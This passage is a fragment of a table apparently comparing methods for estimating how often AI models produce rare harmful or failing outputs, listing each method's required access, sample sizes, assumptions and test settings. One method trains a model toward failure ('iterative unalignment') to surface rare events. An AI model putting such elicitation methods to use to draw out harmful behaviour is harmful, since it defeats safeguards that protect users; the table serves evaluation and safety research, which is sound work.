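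| Logit-path extrapolation | Token probabilities from the target and a less safe model | Up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling when sorting prompts | The log failure rate follows a straight line | Tested on harmful requests |
| ALE | Token probabilities from two checkpoints | 1,024 labelled replies, plus an unlabelled scan | The slope at one setting holds all the way to the target | Tested on short coding tasks |
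| Iterative unalignment | Weights that the evaluator can train | 38,400 replies for training, then about 1,100 for the rarest 50-token events described above | The training signal covers every main form of failure | Tested on words and a profanity score in small models |
| SCARCE | Outputs, labelled examples and the judge's internal states | Tens of thousands of scored outputs per step | The score rises with the chance of harm, and the correction fits the traffic | Depends on an assumed share of hostile users |
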